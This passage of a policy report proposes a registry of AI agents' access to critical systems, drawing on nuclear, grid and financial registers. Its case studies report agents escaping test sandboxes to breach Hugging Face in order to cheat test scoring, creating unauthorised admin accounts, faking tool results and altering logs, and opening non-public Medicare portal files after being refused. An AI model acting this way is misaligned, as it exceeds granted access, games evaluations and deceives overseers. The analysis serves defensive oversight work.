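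Logging so much creates a privacy risk. An agent that audits taxes will handle people's incomes and addresses, and a full log of its actions might copy them into the tower. McMullen argues that most checks need only one fact, such as whether an agent has authority for a task, and that systems should prove that fact without sharing the underlying file. A registry of connections could easily follow this principle because it does not need the data that an agent handles.

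### The European database of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act creates a database of AI systems whose failure could harm people's safety or rights. Article 49 requires providers to register systems intended for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. It files its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on sale. Public authorities that use these systems must register too. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026.

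The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems for critical infrastructure to register them with national authorities instead of in the EU database. These systems are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. National registration keeps sensitive entries off a largely public website, but a fault in a product sold in ten countries could require a search of ten national registers.

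The database records systems because the Act regulates AI much as other European laws regulate products such as lifts and toys. A provider registers before the product goes on sale, when it may have no customers. If Tarn's pump agent counted as a safety component, Tarn would file one entry however many waterworks later used the agent, and the entry would not name them. A regulator could use the entry to find Tarn, then ask Tarn who its customers are. If a utility's engineer had built an agent from a general-purpose model, there might be no product entry to start from.

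### The American bill on agent inventories

In the United States, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but it writes voluntary standards and cannot order companies to keep a list of their agents. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill would give NIST a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would call on organisations to keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", and would also cover security testing and tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

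The inventory would not be compulsory for most companies. CISA would work to ensure that federal civilian agencies apply the standards, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A local water utility that does no work for the federal government could ignore them. The bill may fail, since other AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress. Its supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which would be well placed to sell the identity services that an inventory needs.

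If the bill passed, NIST would have to decide whether "all AI agents" includes an agent's temporary helpers, a problem that one entry per deployment would avoid. It would also have to decide whose inventory should list an agent. Gottheimer says the bill would help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them, but the standards are for organisations that deploy agents. Tarn deploys the pump agent, so the agent might appear in Tarn's inventory but not in Alder Valley's, although Alder Valley's pumps are at risk. NIST could solve this by asking each deployer to list the outside systems its agents can operate, and each owner of a critical system to list the outside agents it admits. A regulator could then compare the two inventories, much as American officials compare the two reports of each plutonium transfer.

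## The agent intrusions of 2026 as a test

In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered outside systems without the owners' permission, so neither OpenAI's inventory nor the owners' would have listed the connection. Two of these intrusions, at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal, left enough evidence to work out what a tool access registry would have changed.

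Four questions apply to each intrusion: was there an authorised connection to record, would a registry have prevented the access, would it have shortened attribution (working out whose agent was responsible), and whom would it have helped to notify?

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face described the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

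| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing which model they used |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and link the intrusion to OpenAI's agents |
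| 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and their agreement with the company excluded questions such as how far the intrusion went.

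A registry would have had no record of the agents' connection to Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had not authorised it. The agents got in partly with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. If Hugging Face had checked those credentials against its own list, it would have found valid accounts belonging to people. OpenAI had authorised its agents to use one internal service, a store of software packages, and they misused it. But a registry limited to high-consequence interfaces would probably have left this service out, since downloading a package looks routine.

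A registry would not have prevented the access either. Even if Hugging Face had refused every unregistered agent, these agents would have passed for human users.

Attribution came four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and nine days after the intrusion began. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

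The companies therefore identified the agents from traces in their logs. With a registry's contact list, Hugging Face could have sent the server name and account details to every registered developer on 16 July and asked each to search its records. OpenAI was already talking to Hugging Face on 17 July, so this might have saved three days. But any saving would have depended on OpenAI searching its records well, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

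A registry would have been of limited use for notifying others. Most of the attack came from an internal research model with no customers, so a search for it would have returned nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. A registry operator could have warned every interface owner with an agent running on Sol, but would have had to explain that the test agents ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

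### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicines. When an Australian agency refused it some data, the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

The access took place on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The delay was just under 83 days, rather than the 84 given in press reports, which mix American and Australian dates.

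On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

| Period | Length | What happened | What might have shortened it |
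|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June – 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody noticed the access | Monitoring at the portal or at OpenAI |
| 12 August – 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia | A reporting deadline |
| 10–11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread | An emergency contact |
| 11–15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the security flaw | Fuller evidence in the first message |
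| 15–22 September | 7 days | The agency had not yet asked OpenAI for details | A procedure for responding to developers |

As at Hugging Face, a registry would have had no authorised connection to record. The agent's task was to find public statistics, so visiting the portal was presumably within its instructions, but opening the internal files was not. A registry would not normally list anonymous visits to a public website.

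The portal would probably not have counted as a high-consequence interface either, because its purpose was to publish figures. Yet the agent created a small test file on the server, which an ordinary visitor should not have been able to do. An owner can classify an interface only by the commands it knows about, and Services Australia did not know about the flaw that allowed this. A registry would therefore not have prevented the access.

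A registry would not have sped up attribution, because OpenAI could identify its own agent once it found the activity. The difficulty was that Services Australia did not know about the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

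A registry could have helped more with notification. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the intrusion for nine days. If the registry had held a 24-hour contact for every interface owner, OpenAI could have reached someone within minutes. The sample connection record gives a contact only for the principal, so it would need another line for the interface owner's contact. But a simple directory of government security contacts would have worked just as well, and would also have covered portals too minor for the registry.

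### Why a list of permitted connections is not enough

Both incidents support the most obvious objection to a tool access registry, which is that it lists only permitted connections. A registry could have been fully accurate in June and July and still not have stopped either intrusion. These were not isolated cases, since OpenAI told the Australian inquiry in October that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The problem also arises outside laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes an agent that hacked a gym's administrative system after its user asked it to book a class.

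Supporters of a registry can reply that a complete list makes unlisted connections stand out. Events inside OpenAI partly support this. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the company's store of software packages, and one of them created a lasting user account. OpenAI found the account on 5 July, after the system had failed. A daily comparison of accounts with authorisations, as in the credential balance, might have exposed it about a week earlier. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

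The same comparison would not have detected the intrusions at Hugging Face, where agents used real people's credentials, or at the Medicare portal, which required no credentials. To notice them, each owner would have had to monitor activity at the interface.

| How an unauthorised agent connects | Would it stand out against a complete list? | What the owner would have to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| It creates a new account | Yes | Every account the system accepts |
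| It forges a credential | Only when it uses the credential | Each login, checked against the record of credentials issued |
| It uses a person's credential | No | Unusual places, hours, speeds or commands |
| It visits a public page | No, because anyone may visit | Unexpected activity on the server, such as a new file |

Hugging Face caught its intruders through this kind of monitoring. Its software used AI to combine warning signs from across its systems, and AI also helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A small water utility might not be able to afford a comparable system, but its pumps accept a much narrower range of commands, which makes unusual ones easier to define.

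The monitoring also has to be fast. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. A quarterly check like the one at power companies would be far too slow, and even a daily check might be. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

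On 27 June, monitoring software alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced it to agents in a security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. A list of permitted connections could have helped if OpenAI had also had a rule to halt any test in which an agent made an unlisted connection. Staff would then not have had to judge how serious the activity was.

Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents altered some logs as well, but the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts. Monitoring records should therefore be stored where the monitored agents cannot write to them.

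A complete list is more useful at the deployer's end. An agent in a security test might need to reach only one or two internal services, so any other outgoing connection should be suspicious. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case and the evidence comes from OpenAI.

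Even this method would work poorly for a research agent that is free to browse the web. It was reasonable for the agent in June to visit the Medicare portal, and only what it did there was wrong.

Gaps in the registry would make the problem worse by causing false alarms. Suppose a country has 50,000 legitimate connections and its registry records 95 per cent of them. The other 2,500 would look like intrusions, and staff who had investigated a hundred of these without finding anything wrong might stop taking the alerts seriously. The reply succeeds only if the registry is nearly complete as well as accurate.

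### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Neither a registry nor monitoring will stop every intrusion, so people also need a way to report the ones that happen. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft of one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion at Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face itself led the drafting.

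Members would report any incident in which an AI system accesses another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This requirement matters because companies often discover these incidents during tests. The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

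| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

In July, once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, well within these limits. In the Medicare case, if SAFE's clock had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the access, the confidential report would have been due on 18 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. SAFE's deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access.

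SAFE would have bound OpenAI only if the company had joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members when the draft appeared. The draft also offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, so a member's lawyers might advise disclosing as little as possible.

A government could remove the first weakness by making reports compulsory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says that in November Australia accepted the 18 recommendations of an official review of the Medicare incident, and that the review said the government should consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has not released the review's findings. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report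 promptly, but that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

### Using incident reports with a registry

Incident reports can explain why an agent misbehaved, which a registry cannot do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into three groups: system factors, such as the agent's training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as its task and tools; and cognitive errors, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases usually lack the most revealing material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because companies contribute voluntarily and consider it sensitive.

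In the OpenAI investigation, the agents' reasoning showed that their most common motive for joining the attack was to find out how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI could use this finding to change how it trains and tests its models. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

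A registry, by contrast, would also record access that has not yet caused an incident, so if a model were reported faulty, the registry's operator could warn the other interface owners exposed to it. The registry would also make incident counts easier to interpret, because ten incidents in a year would be alarming among 200 connections but much less so among 50,000.

SAFE's members would have to preserve evidence of an agent's identity, permissions and credentials. Investigators could compare this evidence with the connection record, which the interface owner would have filed before anyone had a reason to falsify it. The comparison would show whether the agent had more access than its owner had approved. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the contextual causes of incidents.

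SAFE reports and connection records should use the same identifiers for agents, models and interfaces, so that the registry operator can more easily check every reported connection against the registry. If a connection was missing, the operator would ask the interface owner whether the owner had approved the access without registering it or the agent had broken in.

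## How the cases compare, and a registry designed from them

The registers described so far cover very different things, but the designers of each had to decide what gets an entry, who reports it and how soon, who checks it, and who can see it.

| Register | One entry for each | Who reports | When | Independent check | Who can see it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear accounts | Stock or transfer of material | Sender and recipient | Next working day; 10 days for the recipient | Matching reports, inspections | Regulators | Misses undeclared material |
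| US radioactive source tracking | Category 1 or 2 source | Sender and recipient | Next business day | Matching reports | Holders (own entries), agencies | Omits category 3 sources |
| US chemical sites | Site above a threshold | Site | Within 60 days | Inspection of high-risk sites | CISA | Legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Grid access lists | Person with access | Company, on its own list | Before access, then quarterly checks | Audits | Company, auditors | Misses agents on people's accounts |
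| DNA orders | Order | DNA company, mostly voluntarily | Each order | Rarely any | Company | Patchy records |
| US trading audit trail | Step in an order | Brokers and exchanges | Each step | Matching reports | Regulators | Cost |
| EU trading algorithm labels | Algorithm behind a trade | Investment firm | Each trade | None on the choice of label | Supervisors | Firms label the same algorithm differently |
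| EU technology suppliers | Contract | Financial company | Yearly | Automated data checks | Supervisors | Omitted suppliers can go unnoticed |
| Workshop plan for agent identifiers | Agent | Agent, for its principal | On registration | Left to the registry | Counterparties, in part; courts | No list of systems the agent can operate |
| GoDaddy's agent directory | Agent | Developer, voluntarily | On registration | Domain ownership | Anyone | Shows nothing about access |

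### What the lasting registers have in common

American regulators still rely on the nuclear accounts, the source tracking system, the grid's access lists and the trading audit trail. In all four, companies that a regulator already supervises must report or keep records, and those records can be compared with a second record. For example, one company's report of a plutonium transfer can be compared with the other company's report, and a grid access list with the accounts on the system itself.

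Comparing records is useful only if somebody has to explain the differences. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* gives a company 30 days to resolve a discrepancy that the NRC finds in its nuclear accounts. The NRC (2008) introduced a duty to reconcile these discrepancies and, in the same rule, lowered the quantities at which companies must report.

The four registers differ most in where the records are kept. Nuclear companies and brokers send their records to a central database, which lets regulators follow a transfer or an order from one company to the next. Electricity companies keep their own lists, because the grid's rules cover only each company's control of its own systems.

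They also differ in how they identify what they track. The NRC requires manufacturers to give every tracked radioactive source a unique serial number, so the sender and recipient can report the same one. A serial number would not identify an agent as reliably, because a copy of the agent would have the same number.

The design below combines parts of these registers with parts of the proposals for AI agents. No organisation appears to have proposed it as a whole, and nobody has tested it.

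### Which interfaces need an entry

"Severe or irreversible harm" is too vague for an engineer to apply, so each sector's regulator would publish a list of commands that count. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) wants organisations to classify each tool by function, type of access, reversibility and risk before giving it to an agent. Regulators could classify commands by the same criteria.

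Every interface on the list would need a short entry, however small the site. Stricter controls, such as outside inspection, would start at a size the regulator sets, measured across all of a contractor's sites. This would avoid the gap that let investigators assemble a dangerous quantity of radioactive material from small purchases.

The main alternative is to let interface owners classify their own systems. Owners know better than a regulator which valve feeds a hospital, but they can avoid paperwork by labeling a dangerous interface harmless. The registry proposed here would let owners add interfaces to the regulator's list but require the regulator's agreement to remove one.

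### Whether to register the agent or the deployment

The registry would have one entry for each deployment, as recommended earlier. The strongest alternative is to give the agent itself a permanent identity. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an experimental draft posted with the internet's standards body, proposes a permanent identifier and an authoritative record for each "autonomous entity".

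An earlier version, the IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), ties an agent's identity to a chip or smart card containing a secret key that nobody can extract or copy. A fraudster who wanted 100 false identities would have to buy 100 devices. An honest agent could build a reputation that carried over from one utility to the next.

However, that reputation could mislead people if Tarn Automation replaced the model behind its pump agent. The chip and the identity would stay the same, but the old model's good conduct would be little evidence of how the new one would behave.

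The chip is still worth borrowing to protect each deployment's credential. A thief could not copy a key that never leaves the chip, which would remove the main weakness of the credential balance. An intruder who took over Tarn's computer could still send commands through the chip, but only while in control of the computer.

### Who files the reports

The interface owner would file an entry before activating a credential. The deployer would file the short separate report described earlier without seeing the owner's entry. It would also add a code for checking permissions (explained below). The principal would confirm to the registry operator that it accepts responsibility.

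A simpler plan would put the duty on the few large companies that run models. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* describes them as well placed because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. (It calls these companies deployers, a term this report uses differently.) Mallah wants them to require basic registration from customers who run agents on their models, and thinks this could be done without new legislation.

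This would reach many agents through a few companies. But a model company might see a request to "set pump speed" without knowing whose pump it was, and it would see nothing if Tarn ran an openly available model on its own computers. The model company's customer list would be more useful to inspectors. If it showed that Tarn ran agents and the registry had no entries for Tarn, they would have a reason to contact Tarn.

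Every duty needs a named owner. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology, records support for assigning responsibility in advance for each stage of an agent's life, from configuring the model to deployment. In this registry design, the developer would announce model changes and faults, the deployer would report which version it runs, and the interface owner would report what it allows the agent to do.

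### Where to keep the records

The central registry would hold only what it needs for warnings, totals and matching.

| Central registry | Interface owner's own files |
|---|---|
| Deployment identifier, model and version | Test results and approval papers |
| Principal, deployer and interface owner | Network addresses |
| Code for the interface and number of people it serves | The equipment behind the code |
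| Whether the agent can change anything | Exact permissions and working hours |
| Start date, expiry date and emergency contacts | Activity logs |

The central registry would not hold permissions, but the operator could still check whether the owner's version matches the deployer's without seeing either file. It would compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. Alder Valley Water and Tarn would get the same code if their permissions files were identical, and different codes if one file allowed 70 per cent of full pump speed and the other 80.

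Both companies must format the file identically, or a stray space would cause a false alarm. They should also add a shared random number to the file. Otherwise, someone who stole the code could calculate codes for likely permissions until one matched.

The best alternative is a federation, in which each sector or country runs its own registry under common rules. The IETF draft is modelled on the domain name system, where separate organisations set policy, run the registries and register names, so that no single organisation controls identity. A break-in at one registry would expose only part of the data. However, a warning about a faulty model would not reach everyone until the slowest registry had passed it on. Within one country, a central index is a safer way to spread warnings, but regulators should choose its fields and a separate body should run it. Countries could later connect their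 indexes.

### Who can search the registry

Interface owners, deployers and principals would see only their own entries. A regulator would see the entries for its own sector, and the operator's staff would search across sectors when they needed to issue a warning or investigate a mismatch. The software would log every search and the reason for it.

The grid's rules offer a model for choosing those staff. NERC requires companies to control access to both their systems and sensitive information about them. A company must authorise each person based on need and check at least every 15 months that the need remains. When someone leaves, the company must end their access by the end of the next day. Barber notes in *Access Management* that NERC has made access management a compliance priority for 2026, and that managing access often takes continuing coordination between departments. The registry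 should therefore have a short list of users.

An open registry, like the one proposed in Singapore's parliament, would let customers and journalists spot missing agents. If it covered dangerous systems, it would also help attackers choose a target. The registry's operator could instead publish only totals by sector and model, and let interface owners check whether an identifier is valid. It could show an owner the rest of an entry once the principal had named that owner in an application.

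### How long an entry lasts

Entries for agents that can change equipment would expire after six months, at the same time as the agents' credentials. Mallah recommends that permissions lapse unless someone renews them, and criticises the common practice of giving agents broad credentials that last indefinitely.

Radioactive sources stay on the register until their holders report a change, with a yearly confirmation. This takes less work than requiring renewal, and nobody loses access because a clerk forgot to renew it. But agents change faster than radioactive sources, and an entry that continues by default preserves access that nobody uses. Agent entries would therefore expire unless renewed. The operator would send reminders 30 and 7 days before expiry to avoid a sudden cut-off. If no renewal arrived, the utility would replace the agent's credential with a read-only one, and its staff would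 run the pumps.

Before each renewal, the utility would look for evidence about the model's recent behaviour. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", regular reports in which developers would record problems such as misuse, cheating and attempts by agents to escape. A developer could publish one each quarter, in time for every six-month renewal.

Closed entries would stay in a separate offline archive for three years. NERC uses the same period for evidence of compliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies generally keep inventory records for three years after they transfer or dispose of nuclear material. The archive would help investigators if someone discovered an intrusion late, and because it is separate and offline, a thief who broke into the live database would not find the closed entries.

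### What happens when somebody fails to report

A company that found its own mistake would have five business days to correct it, as under the radioactive source rules, and would pay no penalty. Fining honest corrections would encourage people to hide omissions. A stolen credential or a sign of sabotage would have to be reported much faster. The registry could use the limit in the Code of Federal Regulations, which gives a company one hour to report a loss, theft or attempted theft of nuclear material after discovering it.

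If an inspector found the omission first, the company would pay a fine and the cost of an outside audit. A deployer that deliberately concealed connections would lose the right to register new ones. If the pumps depended on an unregistered agent, the utility could limit the agent to read-only access while staff took over, instead of disconnecting it at once.

Some would rely on liability instead of fines. Mallah considers clear liability the most effective way to get organisations to adopt security practices. But liability alone can be too weak an incentive to register, because most unregistered connections will never cause an accident. Suppose a deployer had to pay for all harm from an unregistered connection, and the chance of a $5 million flood was one in a thousand. The expected cost would be $5,000. If registration and testing cost $8,000, a company that considered only money would not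 register. A one-in-four chance of a $20,000 fine would raise the expected cost of not registering to $10,000, and the company would register.

### One record from approval to revocation

The invented entry for the pump agent at Alder Valley could develop as follows.

| Date | Event | Change to the central entry | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | Application | Provisional entry opens | Alder Valley, Tarn and Harrow |
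| 2 November 2026 | Approval | Entry becomes active until 30 April 2027 | Alder Valley |
| 11 January 2027 | Model update | Version 4.2 becomes version 5 | Tarn and Alder Valley |
| 15 February 2027 | Wider permission | New permissions code | Tarn and Alder Valley |
| 1 April 2027 | Change of contractor | Harrow's entry closes and a linked entry opens | Both contractors, Tarn and Alder Valley |
| 18 April 2027 | Revocation | Linked entry closes, with a reason | Tarn and Alder Valley |

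**Approval.** Harrow Pump Services, the maintenance contractor, confirms it will be accountable for the agent. Alder Valley and Tarn file separate reports, and the operator finds they match. The control system then activates the credential.

**Model update.** Tarn's contract requires the developer to give two weeks' notice of a new version. For a week, version 5 runs with a read-only credential beside version 4.2, and engineers compare the pump speeds it suggests with those version 4.2 sets. On 11 January they approve the switch. The registry entry keeps both version numbers and the time of the change.

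**Wider permission.** Demand rises, so Alder Valley raises the agent's upper limit from 70 to 80 per cent of full speed. The central entry already shows that the agent can change equipment, so only the permissions code changes. If an engineer had raised the limit without telling anyone, neither company's file would have changed and the codes would still match. The utility would have to find the error by comparing its file with the settings in the control system.

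**Change of contractor.** Wexcombe Water Services takes over from Harrow but keeps Tarn as its subcontractor. A new entry is safer than editing the principal's name in the old one, because it leaves no doubt about which contractor was responsible on a particular night. Editing would be quicker, since the software is the same. Harrow's credential stops working at midnight, and a new one starts only if Wexcombe has accepted responsibility.

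**Revocation.** Early on Sunday 18 April, Tarn finds signs that an intruder has been using the computer that runs the agent. It phones Alder Valley's emergency contact within the hour, and the night engineer cancels the credential. Cancelling the credential may not stop everything already in progress. Sharma and Shah say that ending an agent should include cancelling its outstanding tool calls, revoking its tokens, closing its sessions and saving a final record. They also call for a plan for any action that nobody can cancel. The agent's temporary helpers lose their tokens too, and the engineer takes over a pump that was already changing speed. Meanwhile, the operator searches for Tarn's name and warns the 19 other utilities where Tarn runs agents.

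### What a second report adds

A registry would miss far fewer connections if both the interface owner and the deployer had to report them, provided the two did not tend to miss the same ones. Suppose there are 10,000 live connections, and each side independently fails to report 5 per cent of them. A registry that relied on one side would miss 500. One that required both to report would miss only the connections that both omitted, which is 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 25.

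Of the other 9,975 connections, both sides would report 9,025. Only the owner would report 475, and only the deployer another 475. Comparing the reports would reveal these 950 omissions as mismatches. Investigating them at two hours each would take 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

Assuming that the two companies' omissions are independent is optimistic. An engineer at the utility and a technician at Tarn might set up a connection one weekend and both forget to tell their offices, or the two companies might misread the same rule. The second report helps less as more of their omissions overlap.

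| How the reports go wrong | Connections missing | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side reports and omits 5% | 500 | None to find |
| Both report, with independent omissions | 25 | 950 |
| Half of each side's omissions are the same | 250 | 500 |
| 80% of each side's omissions are the same | 400 | 200 |
| Both omit exactly the same connections | 500 | 0 |
| Both conceal 100, with other omissions independent | About 125 | About 940 |

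The number of mismatches is therefore a poor measure of quality. When 80 per cent of the omissions overlap, mismatches fall from 950 to 200, but missing connections rise from 25 to 400.

Statistics would not reveal the problem either. The operator could estimate how many connections neither side reported, using the method biologists use to estimate animal populations from two incomplete counts. It would multiply the number that only the owners reported by the number that only the deployers reported, then divide by the number that both reported. If the omissions are independent, this gives 475 × 475 ÷ 9,025, or 25, which is correct. If 80 per cent of each side's omissions overlap, it gives 100 × 100 ÷ 9,400, or about 1, when the true number is 400. Deliberate concealment is just as hard to detect, because 100 hidden connections barely change the number of mismatches.

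An inspector therefore needs evidence that was in neither company's report, such as a random sample of live connections taken directly from the control systems. If 400 of the 10,000 were missing from the registry, a sample of 200 would contain eight of the missing ones on average, but if only 25 were missing, it would usually contain none. The sample would be less useful for finding agents that use people's accounts, because the control system would show them as people.

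The other risk is that both reports exist but disagree. In February 2019, 86 per cent of European derivatives reports could be paired with the other party's report, but the matching rate was only 40 per cent, according to ESMA figures published by A-Team Insight. *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* argued that this cast doubt on the value of two-sided reporting. At that rate, the agent registry would have 6,000 differences to investigate instead of 950.

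Short reports would prevent much of this. If two companies disagree on any given field 1 per cent of the time, and disagreements in different fields are independent, their reports will match 95 per cent of the time with five fields but only 37 per cent of the time with a hundred.

The derivatives data have since improved, as described earlier, but ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) says that second reports are still missing too often in securities financing, in which companies lend shares or bonds or use them to borrow money. Two-sided reporting is worth the extra work for dangerous interfaces, because even one overlooked connection may cause serious harm, but it would be harder to justify for routine tools.

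### The gaps that remain

Reports and inspections together would still miss some dangerous access. The ranking below is a judgement about how much access each gap would hide, since nobody has measured this.

| Rank | Gap | Could the registry narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents that use people's accounts | Slightly |
| 2 | Open-weight agents that people run privately | Only where the interface owner admits them |
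| 3 | Harmless tools that combine into a dangerous capability | Partly |
| 4 | Access through intermediaries | Largely |
| 5 | Foreign deployers | Largely |

People's accounts come first because agents already use them and this use appears in neither report. Quick approvals and an amnesty would bring some of this access into the registry. A utility could also issue physical login keys that a person has to touch, which would stop an agent from logging in alone at night. But an engineer could still log in at the start of her shift and leave the agent working.

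Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who uses it. If a contractor openly connects an agent based on such a model to the pumps, the utility can still record it, and the contractor can file the second report. The registry would not stop someone from using a private agent to break in, and it could help warn that person's next target only if investigators could identify the model.

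The registry may record every connection an agent has and still miss the danger of combining them. Mallah warns that an agent can gradually accumulate data, credentials and influence through actions that are each permitted. The registry could flag known dangerous pairs, such as chlorine dosing and chlorine alarms, for an engineer to review. It would be much harder to recognise a dangerous combination of a laboratory robot, a DNA order and a software tool that no regulator had listed.

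Intermediaries hide an agent behind another company or program. Mallah describes "confused-deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. He also warns that a malicious tool server can change its behaviour after registration. The utility could require each intermediary to register, report its software updates and pass on the agent's identifier with every command. It could refuse commands without an identifier, although a dishonest intermediary could supply a false one.

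A foreign deployer could ignore a fine or refuse an inspection, but it cannot legitimately operate Alder Valley's pumps without a credential from the utility. The law could forbid the utility from issuing one until a domestic company agrees to act as principal and posts a bond. The regulator still could not inspect the deployer's computers, so it would have to test the connection from the utility's end.
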